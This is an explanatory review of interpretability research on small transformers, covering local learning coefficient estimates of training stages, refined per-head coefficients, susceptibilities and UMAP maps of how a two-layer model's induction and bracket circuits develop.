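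*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the estimator comes from the same formula. When $\beta = 1/\log n$, the average of $nL_n(w)$ over the perturbed weights approximates the free energy $F_n$. Substituting that average for $F_n$ in the formula and solving for $\lambda$ gives the estimate.

In examples like this one, a Bayesian learner moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, and the LLC rises at each switch. Hoogland and colleagues therefore looked for stages between plateaus of the LLC. They smoothed the estimated curve and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of the training step was zero or close to it. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the cutoff for "close", but the procedure otherwise needs no human judgement.

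### Stages LM1 to LM5

The language model had about 3.4 million weights and two layers, each with eight attention heads and no MLP. It used a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens and passages of 1,024 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, on part of the Pile, a large open collection of text. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps but used only one in ten checkpoints for most of their analysis.

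| Stage | Training steps | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicting the next token from the current one (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Using positions; predicting common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The developments in the table come from measurements that do not use the LLC. For LM1, the team counted how often each pair of tokens appears in sequence in the training data and compared these frequencies with the model's predictions. The two matched best around the end of the stage. During LM1, the model also got better at completing words such as "te/ll" and "ab/out", where the slash separates two tokens.

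A model that uses only the current token does not need to know where that token is in the passage. The team tested when position began to matter by setting the positional embedding, which encodes each token's place, to zero at every checkpoint. This made almost no difference to the loss until the boundary between LM1 and LM2. After that, the gap in loss between the altered and intact models grew.

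In LM2 the model also became much better at predicting common sequences such as "L/in/ux", compared with its average performance at the same position in ordinary text. By the end of LM2, some of the heads that would later form the induction circuit had started to compose, meaning that second-layer heads were reading what first-layer heads wrote to the residual stream. Neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs showed any sign of induction yet.

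The rest of the circuit formed over the next two stages, LM3 and LM4. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token throughout both stages. Prefix-matching scores rose in two second-layer heads during LM4, and the in-context learning score improved at the same time. The previous-token heads developed across the boundary between LM3 and LM4, which shows that a single mechanism can develop over more than one stage.

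LM4 covers roughly 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens. For these batch and context sizes, the equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to larger models predicts that prefix matching starts to rise near step 1,400, thousands of steps before LM4. The tiny vocabulary and the lack of MLPs may contribute to this discrepancy, but nobody has tested either explanation.

LM5 is the longest stage, at 33,000 steps, and the least informative. The LLC curve contains hints of further divisions, but the estimates are so noisy late in training that the team drew no conclusions from them. The model may still have developed during this stage in ways the team did not identify.

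The team trained the model with five seeds to check whether the stages depended on the seed. LM1 to LM4 appeared in the LLC curve every time, but LM5 split into two stages in three of the five runs. This is good evidence that the curve is reproducible for this architecture and dataset. However, the small vocabulary may exaggerate the plateau at the end of LM1, because a larger vocabulary would make individual token pairs much rarer.

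The same developments can produce different numbers of stages in two closely related models. At step 900, a one-layer version of the model reached its best match to the bigram frequencies, started using positions, and began to improve rapidly at common sequences, just as the two-layer model did. But this was the one-layer model's second stage boundary, because its estimated LLC had already started to fall at about step 400. The team did not closely investigate this extra drop.

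The team looked for changes in structure and behaviour to test whether the boundaries drawn from the LLC were meaningful, but with enough measurements they could probably have found something that changes in almost any stretch of training. The positional-embedding result is hard to dismiss on those grounds, because its onset coincides with a boundary in both models. LM3 is less convincing, since its main development continues into LM4.

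### A second model, and the stages that get simpler

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the analysis on a transformer with 51,717 weights that learned linear regression from context. Each sequence contained eight input-output pairs. The input $x$ was a list of four numbers, and the output $y$ was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weighting changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to work it out from the earlier pairs. The LLC curve again showed five stages, LR1 to LR5, with very little variation between five seeds. Up to step 1,000, the model learned to predict zero for everything, which is the best guess without context. By step 40,000 it had learned to use the earlier pairs. From then until step 320,000 it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on inputs that were much larger than usual. They found no significant change in the last stage.

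Hessian statistics, which measure the curvature of the loss, revealed only one of the four stage boundaries in this model. Between about step 20,000 and the end of the second stage, the LLC was still rising while the curvature was already falling.

The estimated LLC dropped sharply in LR3 and LR4. During these stages, a large fraction of the scaling weights in the final layer normalisation module, which rescales the residual stream before the output is computed, went to zero. This left the model computing its answer from a handful of dimensions. The weights went to zero even though training did not use weight decay, a common setting that pushes weights towards zero. Any later weights that multiply those zeros can vary without much effect, which would raise degeneracy and lower the LLC. The team suspects that this explains part of the drop.

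The LLC also fell during LM3 in the language model, where the cause is less clear. The team suggests it may involve interaction between heads.

The theory only partly explains these falls in the LLC. A solution with the same loss and a lower LLC has a lower free energy, so the theory gets the direction of change right. But an ideal Bayesian learner would have given most of its probability to the simpler solution from the beginning, instead of settling on a needlessly complex one and simplifying it later. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

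### How reliable are the estimates?

The definition of the LLC assumes that $w^*$ has the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. Checkpoints from the middle of training generally don't, because some small changes to the weights would still reduce the loss. When $\gamma$ is too small, the sampling procedure moves in those directions and returns a negative estimate. Hoogland and colleagues used a larger $\gamma$, which pulls the sampler more strongly towards the checkpoint, and obtained stable estimates throughout training, although they had no theory to explain why.

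They speculated that the procedure measures the LLC of some other function, for which the checkpoint is at a critical point. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) develops a version of this idea in which the other function is a loss that counts only the patterns in the data that the model has already learned. Under some technical assumptions, LLC estimation cannot distinguish the geometry of this restricted loss from that of the full loss. A checkpoint is more likely to be a minimum of the restricted loss than of the full loss, but the paper does not claim to fully resolve the problem.

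Another solution is to replace the loss with a measure of how far a perturbed model's predictions have moved from those of the original. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. The divergence is zero at the original weights and never negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum. The method needs no artificial pull and far fewer samples than SGLD. However, it measures a slightly different property, namely how much the weights can vary without changing the model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is accurate.

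The sampler's settings are a more practical difficulty. Steps that are too large make the estimates explode, while steps that are too small keep them from settling before the chain ends. In the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues found that batch size hardly mattered and the amount of data stopped mattering above a threshold. But settings that worked at the end of training could fail earlier, so a researcher has to test them at several checkpoints before trusting a curve. The team also used $\gamma = 100$ for the two-layer language model and $\gamma = 300$ for the one-layer model, which makes the absolute sizes of the two models' estimates hard to compare.

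Even within one model, the absolute values don't look like a count of effective weights. The team's plotted estimates for the two-layer model are around 100, while the theoretical maximum for a model of its size is about 1.7 million. The team set $n\beta$ to 21.7, so an estimate of 100 means that the perturbed models had, on average, a loss 4.6 higher than the checkpoint's. Spreading probability evenly over the 5,000 tokens would give a loss of only 8.5, so perturbations of this size undo much of what training achieved, whereas the exponent is defined in the limit of very small tolerances. The curve is therefore more trustworthy for comparing checkpoints under identical conditions than for measuring the exponent itself.

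The best test of an LLC estimator is a network whose LLC can be calculated exactly. This is possible for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, and Lau and colleagues tested their method on ones with up to 100 million weights. The estimates recovered the true LLC both at minima the team had constructed and at weights found by ordinary training. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses exact values in a benchmark for comparing samplers, but for some types of test case, calculating those values is the main obstacle to using larger models.

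No exact LLC is available for a trained language model. Later work on transformers has used better samplers. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which relates the LLC to how far a model can be compressed, uses a variant of SGLD that adapts its step size. This should help when weights differ greatly in sensitivity, but a sampler that runs well on a large transformer may still give the wrong LLC.

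### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The LLC describes the landscape around a set of weights regardless of how training reached them, so researchers can use it to find stages without assuming anything about Bayesian inference. Such an assumption matters when they use the free energy formula to explain why the stages occur.

A Bayesian learner compares regions of possible weights by their total probability, even when they are far apart. Stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure, follows only the local slope, so it could stay near a poor solution because no downhill path leads to a better one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which argues that alignment requires understanding how data shape a model's structure, acknowledges that training does not necessarily find the weights that are most probable for a Bayesian learner. It defends the theory as a useful guide for experiments.

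*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) questions the starting assumption, arguing that there is little prior reason to expect methods like gradient descent to favour degenerate solutions. The paper studies a noisy process with small learning rates and assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with non-analytic activation functions would need a separate theory. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) tries to relate gradient descent to Bayesian inference more directly.

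As of 2026, no one had established that the theory applies to training by gradient descent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to reinforcement learning, says it has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its link to the stages gradient descent produces in transformers is only a conjecture. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls it "a central open question" whether the geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

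If the connection fails, the stages in the LLC curve would still be an empirical pattern, but the free energy formula would no longer explain them. Researchers would have less reason to expect similar stages in unexamined models.

### Does degeneracy cause the stages?

In the title of an earlier version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues wrote that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development. In the final version, for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they replaced "drives" with "and", and in the abstract they call the results "suggestive evidence" of a link. The new wording describes the experiments better, because the team observed two things changing at around the same time and did not intervene on either.

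Changes in a model's circuits could easily cause the changes in the LLC, rather than the other way around. The LLC also measures complexity, which would naturally change when the model acquires or simplifies a circuit. In that case, the LLC curve would still be useful for detecting changes, but controlling degeneracy would not necessarily control what the model learns.

Unlike the prefix-matching score, the LLC lets researchers detect a change before they understand the mechanism behind it. It can also reveal boundaries between stages that are not obvious in the loss. However, Hoogland and colleagues expect it to show only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning. Because the LLC summarises the whole network, a small circuit with dangerous effects might hardly change it. The LLC also does not show which component changed, so members of the team later developed refined LLCs,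 which they calculate for individual attention heads or particular kinds of text.

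## How individual attention heads take on different roles

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) calculated refined LLCs for each of the 16 attention heads in the language model with stages LM1 to LM5. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibilities, which measure how a head responds when a particular token becomes slightly more common in the training data.

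### The LLC of a single head

To calculate a weight-refined LLC, researchers freeze all the weights outside one component and let only the component's own weights vary. To calculate a data-refined LLC, they measure the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. They can also do both at once. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings of the head's weights whose loss on the chosen text is no more than $\epsilon$ above the loss at the checkpoint. The refined LLC is then

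$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

The same exponent can be expressed in bits. If the LLC is 3, halving the tolerance leaves one eighth of the volume, so specifying a good enough setting of the weights takes three more bits. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a head's refined LLC as a measure of how much information its weights hold about the patterns in the text.

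The refined LLCs of the components do not have to add up to the LLC of the model. Suppose a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, has the loss $(ab-1)^2$. With both weights free, the LLC is 1/2 rather than 1, because a change in $b$ can compensate for a change in $a$. Freezing one weight prevents this, and the other then has a refined LLC of 1/2, so the two refined LLCs add up to 1.

The estimation procedure is the same as for the ordinary LLC, except that the random perturbations change only the head's weights and the loss is computed on the chosen text. It has the same weaknesses, but Wang and colleagues say they have reason to believe that the estimates rank the heads correctly.

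### How the heads diverge

To test whether refined LLCs reflect what heads do, the team first classified the heads without using LLCs. They looked at where each head attends, then replaced its output with its average output (mean ablation) and examined the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. The team writes 0:7 for the last head of the first layer and 1:0 for the first head of the second.

| Type of head | First layer | Second layer |
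|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | |
| Current-token | 0:5 | |
| Induction | | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | 1:0 to 1:5 |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four, that may have other tokens in between, as in "prevent ... from". The eleven multigram heads differ in what they do. Head 1:0 specialises in numbers and phrases such as "years ago", while 1:5 closes brackets and quotation marks.

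The weight-refined LLC curves of the heads look similar early in training but later diverge, and heads of the same type tend to have curves with similar heights, shapes and turning points. In the second layer, clustering algorithms consistently separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. In the first layer, the clusters matched the head types less closely. When the algorithms had to form two clusters, they put multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads. Unusually, this head spread its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text at step 8,500, but it had largely stopped by the end of training.

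The clustering alone is weak evidence, since the researchers had only eight curves per layer and chose the number of clusters by eye. Clusters fitted to one run also sorted most of the heads correctly in three runs with other seeds, which is more convincing. Two of the four runs developed two induction heads and two previous-token heads, while the others developed one of each. Some runs also had no LM3 stage, although Hoogland and colleagues had reported one for all five of their seeds. In every run, however, the refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2.

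In the second layer, the final refined LLC also matched an intuitive idea of complexity. Heads with higher values tended to have learned more distinct multigrams. Heads with lower values followed a simple rule, such as copying what followed the current token earlier in the text or closing an open bracket.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why heads might start alike and separate later. It studies a single attention layer that averages the outputs of its heads. The layer has to find the one token in a sequence that carries a signal, and all other tokens are noise. The signal is a mixture of several hidden directions. At first, every head moves towards the average signal, because that reduces the loss most quickly. Identical heads receive identical adjustments, so heads can separate only through small random differences,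 which come from their initial weights or from training and take time to grow.

If tokens have $D$ dimensions, the heads learn the average signal after a number of samples proportional to $D$, but start to specialise only after a number proportional to $D\log D$. In a simulation with two heads and 10,000 dimensions, learning the average signal took about 1 unit of training time and specialisation began at about 10. The proof assumes a weak average signal and small initial weights, but specialisation followed the same pattern in simulations with larger values. The model has only one layer, so it cannot explain why some heads become previous-token heads and others induction heads. But it shows that heads can specialise abruptly without any change in the data or training procedure.

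### What code reveals about the induction heads

Code repeats variable names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues predicted that the induction heads would have higher refined LLCs on code than on ordinary text. They also predicted lower values for heads whose multigrams are rare in code, and both predictions were correct.

At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but 1:6 had a much higher value on code. The team took this to mean that 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code, and ablated each head to check. The predictions that worsened most without 1:6 involved punctuation and special characters more often than those that worsened most without 1:7.

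The curves on code also suggested that head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before head 1:6. To test this, the team ablated one head at every checkpoint and tracked the in-context learning score, which then depended mainly on the other head. With 1:7 ablated, the score improved around the time the refined LLC of 1:6 peaked. With 1:6 ablated, it improved around the time the refined LLC of 1:7 peaked. Two heads therefore formed at different times within stage LM4, although the stage looks like a single event in the whole-model LLC.

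### The multigram circuit

A single attention head can predict a simple multigram by attending to an earlier token. More complex multigrams may need heads in different layers to work together, and Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this.

The analysis needed text that contained only simple multigrams, and a trained one-layer transformer could supply the equivalent because its heads have no earlier heads to work with. The researchers calculated refined LLCs using the distance between the two-layer model's predictions and the one-layer model's as the loss. A high refined LLC under this loss means that a head holds a lot of information about patterns a one-layer model can learn.

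Until about LM3, the values were close to those on ordinary text. After that, they fell relative to the ordinary-text values in every head. The team expected this for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which had helped to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 and then taken on other roles. But the values for the multigram heads in the first layer fell just as much, even though ablations suggested that these heads mainly predicted multigrams throughout training.

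Head 0:7 may have stopped making its own predictions during training and begun to supply information to head 1:5 in the second layer. At step 8,500, ablating 0:7 mostly affected simple sequences inside words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By the end of training, those sequences had disappeared from its most affected tokens, and many of the new ones were closing brackets and quotation marks. Head 1:5 also specialised in these. Of its most affected tokens, 98% fitted the team's definition of a bracket pattern, compared with 23% for 0:7.

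The team tested this with path patching, which isolates the effect of one component on another. They ran the model with the first-layer multigram heads ablated and saved the output of head 1:5. Then they ran the intact model, replacing only the output of head 1:5 with the saved version. Any increase in loss had to come from losing information that head 1:5 normally receives from those heads.

The procedure increased the loss on artificial sentences with nested brackets, starting at about the point in training where a change of role seemed to occur, based on the refined LLCs. On sentences without nesting, it made predictions worse during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. This makes sense because a head that closes a single pair of brackets only needs to find the opening one, whereas nesting requires it to track which brackets are already closed.

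Wang and colleagues call the cooperation between the two layers the multigram circuit. As far as they know, it is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language. The evidence is strongest for brackets and for head 1:5. For the other heads, it consists mainly of composition scores, which compare the directions one head writes to with those another reads from. These scores rose together during LM4 for all the first-layer multigram heads, but overlapping directions do not prove that the later heads use what the earlier ones write.

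Ablation alone can also distinguish many of the heads. When the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a different text, the final ranking of heads by loss increase was very close to their ranking by refined LLC. Ablation takes less compute and showed more clearly that head 0:0 was unusual, while refined LLCs better distinguished 0:5 and 1:6. The researchers also used refined LLCs to decide where to look for the multigram circuit, but they needed ablations and path patching to confirm it.

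### Susceptibilities

A data-refined LLC applies to a whole body of text. A susceptibility can apply to a single token in a single context. For a head $C$, a context $x$ and a next token $y$, Baker and colleagues define it as

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the average loss over all text, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ after context $x$. Their difference is the token's excess loss. The term $\phi_C$ is the increase in average loss when the head's weights move away from their checkpoint values. The covariance is over the same kind of random perturbations that researchers use to estimate the LLC.

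Suppose there are only three perturbations, and the head's loss contribution $\phi_C$ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The token's excess loss is 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2. A covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

$$\chi = -\left(\frac{0 + 0.02 + 0.06}{3} - 0.2 \times 0.1\right) \approx -0.0067$$

A negative susceptibility means that the head expresses the continuation, or makes it more likely. In that case, the perturbations that most harm the model overall also most harm its prediction of the continuation, so the head's current weights seem to support that prediction.

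If the token's excess losses are in the opposite order, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, the result is about +0.0067. The perturbations that harm the model overall then make $y$ more likely, so the head suppresses this continuation. It might lower the probability of $y$ directly or favour a different token.

This example simplifies the formal definition, in which $\phi_C$ contains a factor that freezes all the weights outside the head. That factor affects every average that includes $\phi_C$, but not the average of the excess loss on its own. The real estimator therefore uses two sets of samples. In the samples $w_t$, only the head's weights vary, and in the samples $w'_t$, all the model's weights vary. With $e$ for the token's excess loss and $r$ for the number of samples in each set, the estimate is

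$$\hat\chi = -\frac{1}{r}\sum_t \phi_C(w_t)\,e(w_t) + \left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_t \phi_C(w_t)\right]\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_t e(w'_t)\right]$$

The second set of samples can change the estimate's sign. If the excess loss in the first example averages 0.15 instead of 0.1 when all the weights vary, the estimate becomes −0.0267 + 0.2 × 0.15, or about +0.0033. Before interpreting the signs, Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average susceptibility over all the sampled tokens, so expression and suppression are relative to how the head responds to other text.

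The sign of a token's susceptibility can depend on context. For head 0:0, "to" typically had a positive susceptibility as an ordinary word in scientific papers but a negative one inside typesetting commands. For induction head 1:7, a slash in posts from the forum Hacker News typically had a positive susceptibility in web addresses and a negative one between alternatives, as in "saving/committing".

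### How susceptibilities relate to refined LLCs

The average of $\phi_C$ over the head-only samples, multiplied by $n\beta$, is the estimate of the head's weight-refined LLC. Now suppose a token in context becomes slightly more common in the data. Perturbations that raise the loss on this token become less likely. If those perturbations also raise the average loss, the average of $\phi_C$ falls, and the susceptibility is negative. A susceptibility therefore approximates the rate at which the refined LLC changes:

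$$\chi \approx \frac{1}{(n\beta)^2}\cdot\frac{\hat\lambda(h) - \hat\lambda(0)}{h}$$

where $h$ is the share of the original data that the token replaces. Baker and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 30, so a susceptibility of −0.01 corresponds to a fall of about 0.09 in the refined LLC when $h$ is 1%. The two quantities do not match exactly, because a refined LLC on the new mixture uses the loss on that mixture, while $\phi_C$ still uses the loss on the original data.

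Researchers can also calculate a head's susceptibility to a whole dataset. Baker and colleagues did this with mixtures in which 10% of the text came from a single source, such as patents or legal opinions. In theory, the average per-token susceptibility for that source should be ten times the susceptibility to the mixture. The fitted ratio was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96. This shows that the two calculations agree, but not that either correctly describes what a head does.

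### Finding the induction circuit in a table of responses

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and put the susceptibilities in a table called the response matrix, with one row per token in context and one column per head. They rescaled the columns to the same average and spread, then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately. This method breaks a table into simple patterns called components. Each component has a number for every row and a number, called a loading, for every column. The first component accounts for as much of the variation as one component can, and each later component does the same for the variation that remains.

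The first component explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads had similar loadings. Word endings, closing brackets and induction patterns were on the positive side, and spaces and the beginnings of words were on the negative side. The team concluded that the model had learned to divide text into words. The estimator may produce some of the similarity between heads, since the average excess loss with all weights varying is the same for every head.

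The second component separated the induction circuit from the eleven multigram heads. Loadings were positive for the circuit's two previous-token heads, current-token head and two induction heads, and negative for the multigram heads. Induction patterns had negative token scores, and word endings had positive ones. A positive loading combined with a negative token score contributes a negative susceptibility, which indicates expression. In this component, the induction circuit therefore expresses induction patterns and suppresses word endings, while the multigram heads do the opposite.

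Baker and colleagues found the same division in all four seeds they examined. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the circuit's positions vary between runs. For example, one seed has a single induction head, at 1:0, while another has two, at 1:1 and 1:3. Wang and colleagues had already identified these heads by other methods, so Baker and colleagues could check their results against that earlier work.

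The second component accounts for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. It barely changed across new samples of tokens, so it isn't sampling noise, but it describes a small difference on top of a much larger shared response. On patent text, for instance, susceptibilities for induction patterns shifted in the positive, suppressing direction in both the second-layer multigram heads and induction head 1:6, but less strongly in 1:6. "Expression" in the second component can therefore mean that a head suppresses a pattern less than other heads do.

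The researchers also used prior knowledge to interpret the numbers that the analysis produced for heads and tokens, supplying categories such as "induction pattern" themselves. The third component was harder to interpret. Three of the five heads with positive loadings were known bracket heads, and closing brackets had a strong negative score, but the role of head 1:4 was unclear.

As a separate check, the team analysed susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints across training. The second component separated the second-layer multigram heads from previous-token head 0:1, and the third identified the two induction heads. This analysis therefore also distinguished multigram heads from induction heads, but no single component contained the whole induction circuit.

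### What the method adds, and what it costs

In circuit analysis, researchers usually choose a behaviour, such as closing brackets, and work back to the heads responsible. With the response matrix, they can start with all the heads and a broad sample of text, then look for groups. This might reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to test for, although the method's clearest success so far is finding a circuit that researchers already knew.

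In the two heads and two datasets that Baker and colleagues compared, per-token susceptibilities also had a negligible correlation with the effects of ablation. One would expect a correlation, because removing a head that expresses a continuation should make that token harder to predict. The researchers also found no consistent relation between susceptibility and the direct effect of a head's output weights on the probability of each token.

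The team takes the low correlation with ablation as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. That may be right, because ablation has known problems. It puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and later layers can partly compensate for the missing head. Susceptibilities use small changes to the weights instead. But the low correlation also means that no independent evidence supports using the words "expression" and "suppression" for individual tokens. The main evidence for the method is the groups of heads it recovers.

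Susceptibilities are also expensive, because each head needs its own set of samples. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost for one checkpoint grows as

$$mC(T + kF)$$

where $m$ is the number of heads, $C$ is the number of samples (around 100), $T$ is the cost of a training step, $k$ is the number of datasets and $F$ is the cost of running the model once without updating it. They say that analysing a whole training run typically costs about as much as the training itself. For their small model, which took about 6 GPU-hours to train, it cost far more. The analysis of whole datasets took about 200 GPU-hours, and the per-token analysis took about 200 more for each seed at a single checkpoint.

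Analysing all 384 heads at one checkpoint cost around $2,000 for the Pythia model with 410 million weights and around $5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion, so 20 checkpoints of the larger model would cost around $100,000. The team thinks a subset of the heads might be enough, and sees no technical barrier to analysing models with 10 billion weights.

It is less certain that the results would be understandable. Baker and colleagues do not expect principal components to be enough for larger models, which learn more complicated patterns. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) instead groups tokens with similar susceptibilities in a Pythia model with 14 million weights. It reports 510 interpretable clusters, including grammatical patterns, code structure and mathematical notation. Half of them match features found by sparse autoencoders. The other half might be structure that the autoencoders miss, or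 groupings of text that do not correspond to a separate mechanism in the model.

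## A map of one small model's structure as it develops

Baker and colleagues' response matrix has a row for every sampled token, which makes hundreds of thousands of rows, too many to find patterns in by reading. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) turned the rows into a map at four points in training. They used the same two-layer transformer, with about 3 million weights, that went through stages LM1 to LM5. The map changed visibly as the induction circuit formed. It also contained a previously unnoticed group of tokens, which suggested that the model keeps track of how many spaces it has just read.

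### Tokens as cells

Biologists who study how an organism develops can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. Each cell's measurements form a long list of numbers called its gene-expression profile. To find groups of similar cells, biologists often plot these profiles with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions and keeps nearby points close together.

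In the analogy, a token sequence stands for a cell. It consists of a context and the token that follows, such as "wa/vel" followed by "ength". The sequence's susceptibility vector, which has one susceptibility for each of the model's 16 attention heads, stands for the cell's gene-expression profile. UMAP turns these vectors into a map, as it does with gene-expression profiles in biology. Two token sequences end up close together if the heads respond to them in similar ways, even when their tokens differ.

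To make each map, the team took 20,000 token sequences from each of 13 kinds of text, including code, patents and emails, which gave a table of 260,000 rows and 16 columns. They rescaled the columns to the same average and spread, then used UMAP to arrange the rows in three dimensions, aiming to keep each row close to its 45 nearest neighbours. They coloured the points by eight patterns, including word starts, word ends, induction patterns, numbers and spacing. UMAP doesn't use these labels, so a cluster of one colour reflects how the heads respond to that pattern.

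Biologists group genes into modules when their activity rises and falls together across many conditions, because they assume such genes share a function. Wang and colleagues look for heads that respond together to changes in the data, and make a similar assumption about those heads.

The analogy is loose beyond the data analysis. Token sequences are inputs to the model, not parts of it as cells are parts of an embryo. The points on the map also don't divide or descend from one another, as cells do. When Wang and colleagues write that tokens "migrate", they mean that the heads respond differently at a later checkpoint, so those tokens appear elsewhere on the new map. Even "expression" is an inexact match, because a gene's activity can't fall below zero, whereas a head can suppress a continuation as well as express it.

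In 1972, the mathematician René Thom proposed that the stages of embryonic development correspond to catastrophes, abrupt changes that singularity theory describes. By analogy, Wang and colleagues conjecture that large changes in the map correspond to specific changes in the geometry of the loss landscape. This is plausible because susceptibilities depend on that geometry, but the team didn't test it. To do so, they would have to identify a specific geometric change and show that it accompanies a particular change in the map.

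### The map at four checkpoints

At the end of training, the map is a long, thin body with coloured bands, which the team calls the "rainbow serpent". It is long because the susceptibilities of all 16 heads rise or fall together along one direction, the first principal component, which accounts for 95.19% of the variation between tokens. Tokens that the heads broadly suppress are at the end the paper calls anterior, and tokens that they broadly express are at the posterior end.

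A model with only two heads would show the same effect. If both heads always had the same susceptibility to a token, every token would lie on a diagonal line. The line would get thicker only if the heads began to respond differently to some tokens.

| Step | Place in training | Main body | Spacing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | End of LM1 | Very thin, with the patterns mixed together | Spread along the whole length |
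| 9,000 | Just after LM3 | Still largely mixed | Some form a separate cluster |
| 17,500 | Just after LM4 | Thicker, with bands of colour | The cluster has joined the expressed end |
| 49,900 | End of training | Clear bands | The cluster is also attached towards the suppressed end |

At step 900, the first component accounted for 98.81% of the variation, even more than at the end, and the heads hardly distinguished between the eight patterns. The estimator may make the heads look alike. A map of the untrained model would have been a useful control for this, but the paper's earliest map is from step 900.

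The average susceptibilities for each pattern then changed rapidly during LM2 and LM3. These averages, which the team calculated from about 2 million tokens, don't depend on UMAP. Word starts and word ends moved in opposite directions, but the paper contradicts itself about which went where. It first places word starts towards the suppressed end of the finished map, then later says they moved to the expressed end and word ends to the suppressed end.

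The later sentence fits the numbers better. Word starts make up 30.2% of the most extreme 1% of tokens on the expressed side of the first component. The later sentence also agrees with the result that Baker and colleagues took as a sign that the model was learning to divide text into words. The timing of the changes suggests that the model learned this mostly in LM2 and LM3. The position of brackets is less certain. Wang and colleagues place them near the expressed end, but in the earlier analysis closing brackets were on the suppressed side.

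The body became visibly thicker during LM4, when the induction heads formed. Its thickness corresponds to the second principal component, which has induction patterns on one side and word ends on the other. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, this component's share of the variation among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The team calculated these shares from the original 16 numbers, so the thickening can't be just an effect of how UMAP draws the points.

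Wang and colleagues call the bands a "direct consequence" of the induction circuit expressing induction patterns while the other heads suppress them. The evidence is less direct than this wording suggests. When Baker and colleagues analysed each layer separately, the second component cleanly separated the circuit's heads from the rest. In the map, which combines the layers, the second component mostly separates the first layer from the second. The circuit's heads still stand out within each layer, so the circuit probably influences the thickening. To show that it causes the bands, researchers would have to prevent the circuit from forming and redraw the map.

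The average susceptibility to induction patterns was small and negative until about step 2,000. It then rose, slowly at first and much faster at some point before step 10,000. A rise means more suppression. Most heads are outside the induction circuit, which may explain why suppression increased while the model was learning to predict these patterns. The heads inside the circuit may also suppress the patterns, but less than the others do.

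The rise began at about the same time as the composition between previous-token and induction heads, and thousands of steps before most of the change in prefix-matching scores. But at step 9,000, induction patterns had not yet separated from the other colours on the map, so someone looking only at the pictures would have noticed the circuit later than someone tracking the averages.

The finished map also contains finer groups. The words "the", "to" and "and" have similar susceptibility vectors and lie along the side opposite the induction patterns. Another streak contains the capitalised words that begin sentences, and a third consists largely of numbers from mathematics questions.

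### The spacing fin

After the changes linked to the induction circuit, the next most obvious change on the map involved spacing tokens, which include spaces, newlines and tabs. The model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, often turns a run of spaces into separate tokens, so an indented line of code can begin with many of them. In the GitHub sample, spacing was the most common of the eight patterns.

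Around step 1,000, the average susceptibility to spacing tokens started to fall in both layers, which means the heads were beginning to express them. By step 9,000, some of these tokens had formed a cluster apart from the main body. The cluster remained separate when the team raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125, which made a false gap less likely. It later reattached to the body, first at the expressed end and then towards the suppressed end. Wang and colleagues call the resulting shape the spacing fin.

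The tokens in the fin are spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens, typically a space after a row of spaces. Tokens farther from the body follow more spacing tokens on average. Some tokens on the rim follow hundreds of others, and the longest run in the sample had 665. Such runs are rare, because the number of spacing tokens, about 42,000 in the whole sample, fell roughly exponentially as the preceding run got longer.

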